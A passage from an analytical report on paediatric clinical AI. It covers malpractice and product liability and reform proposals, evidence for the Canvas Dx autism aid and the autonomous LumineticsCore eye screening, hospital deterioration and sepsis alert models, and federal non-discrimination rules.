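The hospital and the developer may already have agreed on who pays through an *indemnification clause*, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a jury awarded the girl $10 million and assigned 60% of the fault to the hospital and 40% to the developer. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer, it could have to pay the whole $10 million.

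Such a clause does not prevent the family from suing the developer, but other contract terms can affect their case. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death lawsuit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The patient's family had no part in negotiating that licence. The decision comes from only one state, but many vendors use similar wording, and Advisor Pro's label says it does not replace clinical judgement.

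Hospitals can try to shift some liability to the vendor by contract. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* advises that indemnification clauses expressly cover claims arising from algorithmic bias, but warns that vendors may resist broad indemnities. A children's hospital could ask for the clause to name errors that are more common in younger patients. If the product is labeled only for adults, however, the vendor will probably refuse or exclude off-label use.

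### What changes because the patient is a child

A child can have much longer to sue than an adult. Many states pause the time limit until the child turns 18, but some make an exception for malpractice. If the girl was injured in 2026, she could generally sue her doctor in Pennsylvania until she turned 20, in 2036. In California, a child her age must normally bring a malpractice claim within three years, by 2029, but she could bring a product claim against the developer until she turned 20.

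By 2036, the developer might have replaced the algorithm many times. The family would need to know which version produced the recommendation, what data it used and what the doctor saw on the screen. A hospital that deletes these records after a few years could lose evidence that the family needs for its claim and the hospital needs for its defence. Records therefore need to be kept longer when the software is used for children than when it is used for adults.

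Damages can also be much larger. A ten-year-old with a brain injury may need help for 65 years or more. At $40,000 a year, 65 years of help costs $2.6 million before adjusting for inflation or investment returns. She has no earnings history, so economists have to estimate her lost earnings from general statistics. Some states cap compensation for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. In California, the 2026 cap for a non-fatal injury is $470,000 against a doctor. The cap does not apply to a product claim against a software company, which gives the family another reason to sue the developer.

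The parents usually have their own claim for the girl's medical bills until she is an adult. The pause in the time limit for suing normally applies only to the child's claim, so the parents can lose theirs while hers remains open. If the case settles, a judge usually has to approve the amount and may require the money to go into a trust or a restricted account. These rules protect the girl from a settlement that suits her parents or lawyers better than it suits her.

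The defence could also blame the parents, who gave the painkiller and slept through the alarm. Giving a common medicine for a broken wrist is hardly careless, particularly if nobody had told them how it affects the sensor, and sleeping through an alarm at four in the morning is not much worse. But parents of a child with diabetes do so much of the treatment that a defendant can nearly always find something they did wrong.

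In most states, a parent's carelessness does not count as the child's own, but it may still reduce what the child receives. Suppose the jury assigned 20% of the fault to her parents. She could still collect the full award from the hospital in a state where any one defendant can be liable for all of it. If the state makes each party pay only its own share, she could lose a fifth of her compensation, since few children will collect from their parents.

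The software's label covers the girl's age, but using it would be off-label if she were five. Off-label use does not prove negligence, but the family could use it as evidence that the doctor needed a reason and should have watched her more closely.

The girl's case would most likely end in a confidential settlement. The doctor's log and the label's warning are strong evidence for the family, and a jury would sympathise with an injured child. The hospital or its insurer would probably pay most of the money. Nobody outside the case would learn how the defendants had divided the blame, so the next family would have no precedent.

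### Proposals to change who pays

#### The clinician remains responsible

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, took the simplest position in its April 2024 guidance: a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations and is accountable for any resulting harm. The guidance, which doesn't bind courts, also advises doctors to be able to give a reason for following or rejecting a recommendation. Making the doctor accountable gives an identifiable person, who could lose their licence, a reason to check what the AI recommends.

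The main objection is that doctors may be responsible for things they cannot check. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, where the doctor may be unable to verify the inputs. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whom Bettelheim quotes, argue that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see that person as controlling the technology. The objection is weaker in the girl's case because her doctor could have asked about painkillers. It would be much stronger if the developer had changed the algorithm without saying so.

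#### Shared liability

*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a framework, set out by the AMA in the autumn of 2026, that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for its harmful errors. It also wants AI companies to disclose performance data and carry enough liability insurance, which matters because a small developer could go bankrupt before a child's claim reaches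 court.

The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in this outcome. The proposal also depends on what "as intended" means. The intended use of insulin software includes a clinician's review, and the family would argue that 40 seconds without a question about medicines was not a review. If any approval counted, the law would protect careless doctors. Requiring a careful review would avoid this, but the proposal would then add little, because ordinary negligence law would already protect a careful doctor. The proposal is stronger for compulsory software, where the doctor has little choice.

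Dividing responsibility may also make a lawsuit slower and more expensive for the family, since each defendant can hire experts to blame the others. Device makers may resist taking on more responsibility. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, their trade group, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

#### Enterprise liability

Under *enterprise liability*, the hospital or health system would be liable for all injuries caused by negligence in its care, and could then recover money from the developer under their contract. The family would sue one defendant, which could usually pay. This suits the girl's case well, because the hospital controlled the doctor's workload and was better placed than her parents to negotiate with the developer.

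It could also discourage hospitals from using software that helps. Suppose dosing errors in a region injured 30 children a year, and hospitals had to pay for 10 of those injuries. If new software cut the total to 12 but the law made hospitals pay for all of them, 18 fewer children would be hurt, but hospitals would pay for two more injuries than before, so some might decline the software. Small clinics would struggle most, because they have less bargaining power over indemnities and fewer patients to spread the cost across.

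#### No-fault compensation

A no-fault fund, perhaps paid for by a fee on each AI product or use, would compensate injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence. The United States already has such a fund for vaccines, financed by a tax on each dose, and Virginia and Florida have funds for certain severe birth injuries. A child could receive money for care within months, without a lawsuit in which the hospital blames the parents.

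But the fund would still have to decide whether the software caused the injury. A seizure after an AI-approved dose increase might come from exercise, a faulty pump or a missed meal, and children with diabetes sometimes have severe lows without any error. Birth-injury funds have also disappointed families. Florida raised its payments in 2021 after parents complained that the state's fund denied them needed care. And if every developer paid the same fee, a developer would gain little by being careful. Fees that rose with a product's injury rate would help, but the rates for children would be unreliable because the numbers are small.

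#### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* protects a defendant who has met specified conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish certain technical documentation. Supporters expect this to encourage openness and innovation. A different safe harbour could protect a doctor who followed a documented review procedure.

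The main objection is that a product can be badly designed even if the company describes its weaknesses accurately. In the girl's case, the developer had disclosed the problem with medicines, so a shield based on disclosure could remove the design claim and leave her with claims only against the doctor and hospital. If the doctor also had a safe harbour, the girl might receive nothing. A narrower rule would protect a developer only for age groups in which it had tested the software and published the error rate. Companies would then have a financial reason to study children instead of leaving the age off the label.

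## Diagnosis with and without a clinician: autism and diabetic eye disease

Canvas Dx, from the California company Cognoa, helps doctors decide whether a young child has autism, but the doctor makes the diagnosis. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage and reports a result that no clinician has reviewed. Neither system gets the rapid feedback that a closed-loop insulin pump does, so a wrong diagnosis can stand for a year or much longer.

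### How Canvas Dx reaches an answer

No blood test or scan detects autism, so specialists diagnose it from a child's behaviour. They can do this reliably at 18 months of age, but the average age at diagnosis in the United States is over four, partly because families may wait up to 18 months to see a specialist. These figures come from *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022), the main study of Cognoa's diagnostic software, Canvas Dx. Only about 1% of autistic children get their diagnosis in primary care, and Cognoa designed the software for doctors there.

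The software combines answers to 64 questions from three people who do not see each other's answers. A parent answers 18 or 21 of them on a phone, depending on the child's age, and uploads two short home videos. A trained analyst watches the videos and answers 28 or 33. The child's doctor answers the last 13 or 15. The algorithm never processes the video itself, so the system relies heavily on human skill. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) reports that analysts need a master's degree and at least five years of work with autistic children.

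A trained model turns the answers into a number between 1 and 6. According to Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, which reproduces the FDA's 2021 De Novo summary, the software compares this number with two thresholds. The result is positive for autism if the number is above the upper threshold and negative if it is below the lower one. The software gives no result if the number falls between them.

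*Abstention* means withholding an answer in doubtful cases. Many children with language delay or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) behave in some of the same ways as autistic children, so a forced answer would often be a guess. Moving the thresholds closer together would give more children an answer, but more of the answers would be wrong. Cognoa and the FDA agreed that more than 65% of positive results and more than 85% of negative results had to be correct, but they set no minimum for how many children had to get a result.

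The label covers children aged 18 to 72 months whose development concerns a parent or professional. According to the label, results may be unreliable in children with epilepsy, deafness, fragile X syndrome and several other conditions. Some of these conditions are more common in autistic children, so the warning excludes part of the group that most needs a diagnosis.

### What happened to 425 children

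Megerian and colleagues enrolled 711 children at 14 sites in six states. The pandemic interrupted the study, and 425 children completed both the software's assessment and a specialist's. A second specialist reviewed each case, and if the first two disagreed, a third decided.

| Canvas Dx result | Autism, according to specialists | No autism | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
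| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The software gave an answer for only 135 children, or 32%. Among them, its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 78.9%. Its positive results were correct in 80.8% of cases (the *positive predictive value*) and its negative results in 98.2%.

These figures exclude the other 290 children, 58 of whom were autistic. Megerian and colleagues calculate that sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5% if the software could not abstain. That calculation counts every missing result as an error, whereas a model forced to choose would get some of them right. The two percentages are more useful as a measure of how often the software gave a correct result. It identified about half of the autistic children and ruled out autism in fewer than a fifth of the others.

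All 15 children with a false positive had another developmental or behavioural condition, and in a third of these cases one of the specialists had also diagnosed autism. The FDA reasoned that such children might still benefit from autism therapy, though it could delay the correct diagnosis. It also counted earlier diagnosis as a benefit, comparing an average age of 2.8 years in the study with 4.3 nationally. But the study's average was necessarily low because it admitted only children under six.

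### Why a positive result still needs a doctor

The value of a positive result depends on how common autism is among the children tested. In the study, 29% of the children were autistic. The software called 51.6% of the autistic children positive and 5% of the others. If those two rates stayed the same, 1,000 children in other settings would get these results:

| Share of tested children who are autistic | Correct positives | False positives | Chance that a positive is correct |
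| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29%, as in the study | 148 | 35 | 81% |
| 10% | 52 | 45 | 54% |
| 3.2%, the US rate among eight-year-olds | 17 | 48 | 26% |

The last row describes testing every child, whether or not anyone is worried, which the label does not allow. That row may also be too pessimistic, because none of the study's 40 children without a developmental condition got a false positive. The middle row is realistic for a doctor who tests many children with speech delay and few with signs of autism. If that doctor treated every positive as a diagnosis, nearly half of those diagnoses would be wrong.

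The same effect appears within the study. A positive result was correct for 51 of 58 boys but only 12 of 20 girls. Specificity was similar (82% for boys and 75% for girls), but 57% of the boys who got an answer were autistic, compared with 29% of the girls. A doctor who quotes the overall figure of 81% to a girl's parents may therefore overstate the chance that she is autistic.

The clinician has to add what the software lacks, including the child's history and the likelihood of autism before the test. FDA (2022) placed all autism diagnosis aids in the same middle risk class, with special controls that require the label to state that the software is not a stand-alone diagnostic. The clinician remains legally responsible for the diagnosis and will find it hard to blame a wrong diagnosis on the software's positive result.

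### Canvas Dx in everyday clinics

Later studies report that the software gives results for a larger share of children and has better predictive values. *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* summarises a 2025 analysis by Salomon and colleagues of 254 children whose doctors had prescribed the software. The software gave 63% of them a result, and 92.4% of the positive results were correct, up from 80.8%.

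Most of that improvement probably arose because a larger share of the children were autistic, not because the software was more accurate. Sensitivity was 99.1% and specificity 81.6%, close to the earlier figures. Together with the predictive values, they imply that about 69% of the children who got an answer were autistic, compared with 47% in the original study. At 47%, the newer sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 83%. The specialists who provided the comparison also judged from the software's inputs without examining the children, so they could not notice anything that the questionnaires and videos had missed.

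Sohl and colleagues tested the software with seven primary care doctors in Missouri already trained to diagnose autism. The software gave a result for 42 of the 80 children, and the doctors agreed with every one. They saw the result before making their diagnosis, so their agreement might reflect automation bias, but it might equally mean that the software was right. Only 32 of the children were not autistic, so at its original false positive rate the software would have wrongly flagged one or two of them.

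On average, a diagnosis took 39 days from enrolment, while nearby specialist centres had waits of 180 to 264 days. Cognoa sponsored the study. It had no comparison group, so its results can't separate the effect of the software from that of having trained doctors nearby. Those doctors diagnosed or ruled out autism in all 38 children for whom the software gave no result. Only two children got a negative result from the software, so it rarely helped to rule autism out.

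The most recent study, *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026), took place in a specialist clinic in Washington, DC. The software gave a result for 22 of 28 children, with one false positive and one false negative. Again, the specialists knew the software's result. One said it had confirmed their impression without necessarily changing the diagnosis, and thought the software might be more useful to less specialised colleagues.

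Resnik and colleagues also describe a newer feature that divides the children without a result into low, moderate and high likelihood of autism. In the data used to develop it, 5% of the low group, 25% of the moderate group and 35% of the high group were autistic. This gives the doctor some idea of whom to refer first. But "high" could easily be misread as a weak positive, even though nearly two-thirds of the children in that group were not autistic.

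In April 2025, the FDA cleared a plan that lets Cognoa move the thresholds, retrain the model and add questions without a new submission. The company did no new clinical testing for this clearance, according to Innolitics' *Canvas Dx*. The stated aim of moving the thresholds is to give more children an answer while maintaining or improving predictive values. Those values could stay high even if specificity fell. If 69% of the children who got an answer were autistic, a version that wrongly labelled half of the others as autistic would still have a positive predictive value of about 81%. Doctors therefore also need to know the specificity of each new version.

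### An eye test that no clinician reads

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called *diabetic retinopathy*. It may cause no symptoms until sight is at risk, so guidelines recommend regular eye exams. Children with type 2 diabetes should start at diagnosis, and those with type 1 should start within three to five years of diagnosis, once they are over 11. Only 35% to 72% of young people with diabetes get the recommended exams.

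LumineticsCore lets a diabetes clinic do the eye exam during an ordinary visit. An operator without specialist training photographs each eye twice, and the software prompts the operator to retake poor pictures. Within a minute it reports either that disease is present and the patient should see a specialist, or that it is absent and the patient should return in 12 months. A third output, "insufficient image quality", concerns the photograph, unlike abstention in Canvas Dx. If the picture is clear but the disease is borderline, the software must still report disease as present or absent.

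The FDA authorised LumineticsCore for adults in 2018, making it the first diagnostic AI authorised in the US to work without a clinician's interpretation. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* gives its sensitivity in the main trial as 87.2% and its specificity as 90.7%. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) states that the label did not cover anyone under 22, and that the FDA had cleared no autonomous system of this kind for children. Under those terms, using LumineticsCore on a child is off-label.

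### The ACCESS trial

Wolf and colleagues nevertheless tested it on young people, in a randomised trial called ACCESS at two Baltimore sites. The 164 participants were 8 to 21 years old and had not had an eye exam in the previous six months. The researchers gave 81 the AI exam at the clinic and referred the other 83 to an eye care provider, with a scripted explanation and a handout on how to get an exam.

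All 81 patients in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 18 of the 82 (22%) whom the researchers could analyse in the other group. The AI group's result was almost guaranteed, since the exam took about ten minutes and the patients were already there. The other group's result is more informative, because nearly four in five still had not had an exam after six months, despite a deliberate effort to explain it to them.

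The software reported disease in 25 participants, of whom 16 (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but those 25 participants had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the referral group had only been told that they should have a check. Similar shares of each whole group saw a provider, 16 of 81 in the software group and 18 of 82 in the referral group, but the 16 had all been told that they might have disease.

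A retina specialist re-read all the photographs and found that the software had missed no cases and had a specificity of 78.9%. These figures imply that about 10 of the 25 people it flagged had the disease and 15 were false alarms. Since the researchers assigned the groups at random, roughly 10 people in the referral group probably had it too, but the 18 exams in that group found no cases.

The specialist's review was a safety measure, so no participant depended on the software alone. The trial is therefore good evidence that an exam on the spot reaches more children, but weaker evidence that leaving out the specialist is safe. The software missed none of the ten cases, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of one in four. An earlier study of young people by the same group found a sensitivity of 85.7%, so about one case in seven went undetected. Michael Abramoff, an author of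 the trial, founded Digital Diagnostics, which makes the software.

### The developer's offer to accept liability

A doctor who uses Canvas Dx can disagree with it, but a diabetes doctor who uses LumineticsCore usually lacks the training to read a retinal photograph, and the system is designed so that they don't need to. Holding that doctor responsible for a misreading would make little sense, and only the developer can fix the algorithm. In 2019 the AMA adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and must accept it, for example by carrying insurance.

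Digital Diagnostics says it accepts this liability and carries malpractice insurance, an unusual commitment for a vendor. This gives the company a reason to avoid missing disease, but a company that pays for missed disease and not for false alarms could be tempted to refer too many patients.

The commitment covers only some harms. In a 2020 article with two co-authors, Abramoff argued that developers should be liable for harm from a system's output when clinics use it properly and within its label. The promise best fits a case in which the software tells an adult with clear photographs that no disease is present, and the adult loses sight from retinopathy that was visible in them. If the operator mixes up two patients' photographs, the clinic is at fault. The clinic is probably also at fault if the software detects disease and nobody makes sure that the patient sees a specialist, which matters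 because 9 of the 25 in ACCESS did not go. The promise also would not naturally cover a different eye disease that the software does not look for but an eye doctor might have noticed.

The promise's terms would not cover a fifteen-year-old whose case was missed, because the use was off-label. The family could still bring a product claim against the developer, but the clinic would be in an awkward position because it chose the off-label use and had no clinician read the images. So the promise is weakest for the patients in whom ACCESS found such a large benefit.

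A children's clinic could ask the company to extend its promise, in writing, to patients of specified ages. The contract should also cover the longer period in which a child may be able to sue. If the company refuses, the clinic could pay a specialist to re-read the photographs, as the trial did. That would protect children, but the company might then argue that the specialist had taken over responsibility for the diagnosis.

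### When leaving out the clinician helps

LumineticsCore can miss cases that a correct exam would find, but many children get no exam. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 young patients with diabetes, 60 of whom have eye disease. With the earlier study's sensitivity of 85.7% and specificity of 79.3%, LumineticsCore would find 51 of the 60 and miss 9. It would also refer 195 patients without the disease. If 64% of those with a positive result went to a specialist, 33 of the 60 patients with eye disease would be seen.

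If the clinic referred everyone and 22% went, a specialist would see 13 of the 60. At 72%, the top of the range for young Americans, a specialist would see 43, and the machine would be the worse choice. The two methods do equally well when about 55% of referred patients go. This estimate is rough because it assumes specialists miss nothing and relies on a follow-up rate from 25 people. But it suggests that a clinic should find out how many of its patients get their exams before it buys the software.

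The children who benefit most are probably those the present system serves worst. In ACCESS, 83% of participants who had never had an eye exam were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, compared with 37% of the others. However, patients who did not follow up after a positive result were also more often on Medicaid, though there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. A clinic could use some of the money it saves on specialists to book follow-up appointments and arrange transport.

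Errors in eye screening are also easier to correct. A child whose retinopathy is missed should have another exam a year later, and the disease usually progresses slowly. The software may miss it again for the same reason, but the clinic can have a specialist re-read a sample of the negative results in a few minutes each. A false alarm usually leads to one unnecessary appointment for the family.

A mistaken autism diagnosis has no such routine correction. It can determine a child's schooling and therapy, and how the child and parents understand later difficulties, while the language disorder or ADHD behind the behaviour goes untreated. After a false negative, a toddler can miss therapy at the age when it may help most. Even specialists are often unsure. In Megerian and colleagues' study, the first reviewer disagreed with the diagnosing specialist in 21% of cases. An autonomous version of Canvas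 Dx would issue final diagnoses in some of these disputed cases.

Keeping a doctor in the diagnosis also has a drawback if it means that a two-year-old waits a year for an appointment. But therapy does not always have to wait, because in the United States a child under three with a developmental delay can qualify for publicly funded early intervention without an autism diagnosis. A doctor could use a positive result, or even the lack of a result, as a reason to start that help at once and leave the diagnosis to a specialist.

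## Hospital models that predict when a child will deteriorate

Canvas Dx and LumineticsCore assess a child when a doctor or clinic decides to use them. Hospitals also run models that continuously score every child on a ward and alert staff when a child seems likely to get much worse. Some of these models are for sepsis, and others cover any *deterioration*, which usually means an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. More than 40% of these events may be preventable, according to *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*. Many hospitals build such models from their own records or adjust a vendor's model to suit their patients.

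### An alert built in Norfolk, Virginia

*Predictive Inpatient Screening Tool Improves Outcomes for Children at Risk* (2026) describes an alert that the 266-bed Children's Hospital of The King's Daughters built for children on general wards whose infections could become dangerous. The developers searched 10,992 admissions from 2018 and 2019 for likely cases. Clinicians reviewed these and confirmed 83 in which an infection had led to organ failure or something close to it. The developers then used a statistical method, lasso regression, to select the measurements that best predicted these cases and give each one a weight.

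The candidate inputs included heart rate, breathing, blood pressure, temperature, blood tests, neurological checks and evidence of infection. The developers used records from more than 200 hospitals to work out the normal range of vital signs at each age. For children who became ill later in their stay, they trained the model only on data from at least six hours before the child's worst point. Otherwise the model might have learned to recognise emergencies that staff could already see.

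A score of 5.0 triggers the alert, which pages the nurse in charge of the ward. The nurse tells the doctor on call, often a trainee, who must inform a senior clinician and write an assessment in a form that opens with the child's record. At a score of 4, the system doesn't page anyone but lists measurements that nobody has taken recently, because a child can score low for lack of data. The list could reveal omissions like the missing heart rate reading in William Mead's case.

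### Results without a control group

From May 2023 to January 2024, the hospital ran the alert silently, recording scores without showing them to staff. After the alert went live in February 2024, children's scores fell more in the 48 hours following an alert than they had in the silent period. The developers concluded that the children were improving faster.

That conclusion is weak because the study measured success by the alert's own score. A drug that brought down a child's fever could lower the score without treating the infection. The comparison also left out children who moved to intensive care within the 48 hours. If the live alert got the sickest children there sooner, those left on the ward would look healthier even if nobody had recovered faster. The silent period did not include February, March or April, so the two groups probably had different winter viruses.

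Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio, tested its models against actual emergencies. *The Deterioration Risk Index* (2023) describes three models, one for children with heart disease, one for children with cancer and one for all other patients. On past records, they detected 53% of deterioration events, compared with 22% for the hospital's existing warning programme. The gain was largest in heart patients (73% against 18%) and cancer patients (81% against 27%), two groups that the Norfolk alert excludes. When an alarm sounds, staff assess the child and hold a bedside meeting within 30 minutes, according to the hospital's *Using Machine Learning in the Electronic Medical Record to Save Lives* (2023).

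In an 18-month pilot, the hospital recorded three deterioration events, compared with the 13.1 expected from earlier years' rates, a fall of 77%. Neither chance alone nor the model alone is likely to explain the whole fall. If the model detects 53% of events, or 73% in heart patients, preventing every event it detects would cut the total by less than 77%. Staff training, luck or a change in the patients probably contributed, and the pilot began in early 2021, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital.

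A third model, pCART, was also evaluated in a before-and-after study, *Machine Learning-Based Pediatric Early Warning Score* (Bartlett, Carey and colleagues, 2025), which followed children who scored 92 or more. The share who died or needed a ventilator or drugs to support their circulation within 12 hours fell from 1.4% of 2,763 children before to 0.4% of 3,943 afterwards. The second group was larger and may have been less ill, which would lower the percentage. However, the number of children with these outcomes also fell, from about 39 to 16, so the larger group cannot be the whole explanation. The study found no change in the number of transfers to intensive care.

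Randomised trials are difficult on children's wards because few children die there. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises a trial that randomised hospitals to use a bedside warning score or continue with usual care. The score was associated with fewer deterioration events but did not reduce overall mortality, which was below 0.2%. A trial would need roughly 110,000 children in each group to reliably detect a fall in mortality from 0.2% to 0.15%, and more if it randomised whole hospitals.

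Hospitals can still compare wards over the same period, which removes the problem of different seasons, although staff may move between wards and take their habits with them. Two health systems made this comparison with CONCERN, a score based on how nurses record their observations. In total, 37 units used the score and 37 gave usual care. Becker's Hospital Review reports the results in *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*.

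### The HeRO trial in premature babies

Very premature babies die far more often than children on ordinary wards, so a trial can measure deaths. The best-known one, published in 2011, tested HeRO, a monitor that analyses the heartbeat. Before sepsis becomes obvious, a premature baby's heart rate often varies less than usual, with brief slowdowns. HeRO combines these signs with a measure of irregularity to score the risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours. A score of 3 means three times the usual risk. *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis* reports that average heart rate rose only from 159 to 160 beats a minute near diagnosis, which is too small a change for a nurse to notice.

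The trial enrolled 3,003 babies weighing under 1,500 grams at nine intensive care units and randomised whether staff could see the score. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* reports that 8.1% of babies died when staff could see the score, compared with 10.2% when they could not, or about one fewer death for every 48 babies. Among babies who developed an infection, the death rates were 11.8% and 19.6% respectively.

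This is much better evidence than there is for the ward models, but it is not conclusive. The relative reduction in deaths was 22%, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 39%. The trial's main planned outcome, days alive without a ventilator, did not differ significantly. The result for infected babies is also less certain than the overall result. If staff who saw a high score took more blood samples, they would have found more mild infections, which would lower the death rate among infected babies even if no more of them survived.

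*Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis* points out that the score's predictive value depends strongly on how premature the baby is, so the same score can mean different things for babies born at different stages of pregnancy. Staff in the trial were not told how to respond to a high score, so it is unclear what they did differently to save lives.

### How many alerts are right

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 children a year, of whom 1%, or 100, develop sepsis. A model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would correctly flag 80 of those 100 children and falsely flag 495 of the others. A stricter threshold that lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 98% would reduce the false alarms to 198, but the model would correctly flag only 60 children with sepsis.

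| Threshold | True alerts | Cases missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| Stricter | 60 | 40 | 198 | 23% |

The stricter threshold removes 297 false alerts but misses 20 more children with sepsis. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what staff do after an alert. A nurse's visit is a small burden, while unnecessary antibiotics and blood tests can harm a child.

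This problem is especially difficult in paediatric emergency departments. The Norfolk team, whose hospital has run an emergency department alert since 2017, explains that doctors there have little data when a child arrives and that severe sepsis is rare. If an automated system screens every arriving child, most of its alerts will therefore be wrong, and staff tire of them. Some departments have a nurse or doctor examine each flagged child before the full sepsis response begins. If that step kept 90% of the true alerts in the first row and removed 80% of the false ones, 72 true and 99 false alerts would remain, so 42% would be right. But it would also dismiss eight children with sepsis whom the model had flagged.

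Results from real wards can be worse than those in the table. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a model silently for 90 days in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. It detected 73% of 99 critical events at least an hour ahead, compared with 39% for an existing rule-based tool and 23% for staff at their twice-daily meetings. But the model correctly predicted a first critical event in only 12% of admissions with an alert, and only 4% of its individual alerts were right, compared with 10% of the staff's warnings. The model scored each child every half hour, so a child with a long stay could trigger many false alerts, even though the system waited 12 hours after each alert before sending another.

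The percentage of alerts that are correct also depends on which outcome counts as correct. In Norfolk, 43.6% of alerts were for children whose illness the hospital later coded as major or extreme. That group is much broader than the cases clinicians confirmed by reviewing records, of which there were 50 among the 4,050 admissions in the silent period. At the reported sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 93.6%, about 14% of alerts would have been for one of those 50 cases.

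False alarms take staff time that other children need. Nationwide Children's model raised 121 alarms for each event it detected. If two people spent ten minutes on each alarm, they would spend about 40 hours of combined staff time per detected event. The previous programme raised 276 alarms per detected event, so the new model was still a large improvement.

### What a hospital AI committee has to do

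Under the FDA's guidance, an alarm for urgent decisions counts as a device. But a hospital that builds a model for its own patients is not selling it, and *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes that such models frequently fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. The hospital is then responsible for checking the model, often through an AI committee, and could face a negligence claim if it fails to do so.

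The committee should first test the model on the hospital's own patients, preferably in a silent trial, before anyone acts on it. It should also check which predictors the model uses. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes a sepsis model that used prescriptions for intravenous antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who have prescribed those antibiotics already suspect an infection, so the alert comes too late to help.

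The test should also report results by age. Anoop Mayampurath, one of pCART's developers, says in SCCM's *A Novel Machine Learning Model* that this is especially important in paediatrics. But a single hospital seldom has enough cases. Tweedy and colleagues planned to check whether their model's sensitivity differed by sex, race, ethnicity and insurance, but not by age. Only 14 of their patients aged 12 to 18 had a critical event. If a model detected 10 of 14 events, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 42% to 92%. Hospitals would have to pool their results to get a much more precise estimate.

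After launch, the committee has to watch for *drift*, a change in performance as patients, equipment or record-keeping change. Models with fewer inputs have fewer things that can go wrong. The Philadelphia model used 550 variables, but a version with only 12 still detected 69% of events, compared with 73% for the full model.

Drift is hard to measure when a model works well. If staff respond to an alert and prevent the emergency, the records contain an alert but no emergency, which looks like a false alarm. A committee that looked only at predictive value might therefore switch off a model that was helping staff prevent emergencies. Recording what staff found and did after each alert would help separate prevented emergencies from false alarms.

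The committee also needs the power to switch a model off. The criteria for doing so should be agreed in advance, and someone who can do it should be available at night. Staff who have come to depend on the alert will need a replacement, such as the older warning score or more frequent checks by nurses.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance covering much of this work. The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition is a group of hospitals and technology companies. Their guidance recommends a formal governance structure, local checks for bias, continuous monitoring and confidential reporting of safety incidents. It is voluntary and not specific to children. *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, accuses the Biden administration of outsourcing regulation to the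 Coalition and giving large companies power over start-ups. Voluntary guidance gives those companies little direct power, but the concern would be more serious if the Joint Commission required hospitals to follow the guidance for accreditation, which many rely on to qualify for Medicare payments.

### The federal rules on age and transparency

Hospitals that receive federal health funding must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through *patient care decision support tools*, under section 92.210 of the federal health department's non-discrimination regulations. These tools include paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Since 1 May 2025, these hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk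 of discrimination from those tools.

A children's model usually needs age as an input, so hospitals comply by checking whether the model makes more errors at some ages, rather than by removing age. The rule sets no maximum error rate. Its duty to identify tools covers only those that measure a protected characteristic, such as age. A hospital might therefore leave an adult model that ignores age off its list, even though that model could be the most dangerous one for a toddler. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

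In October 2025, a federal court struck down gender identity provisions in the same regulations. The Federal Register notice from the health department (HHS) lists the void parts, and section 92.210 is not among them. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against age discrimination. How actively it will enforce them for software is less certain. The American College of Radiology noted before the 2025 deadline that the department had removed several online compliance resources.

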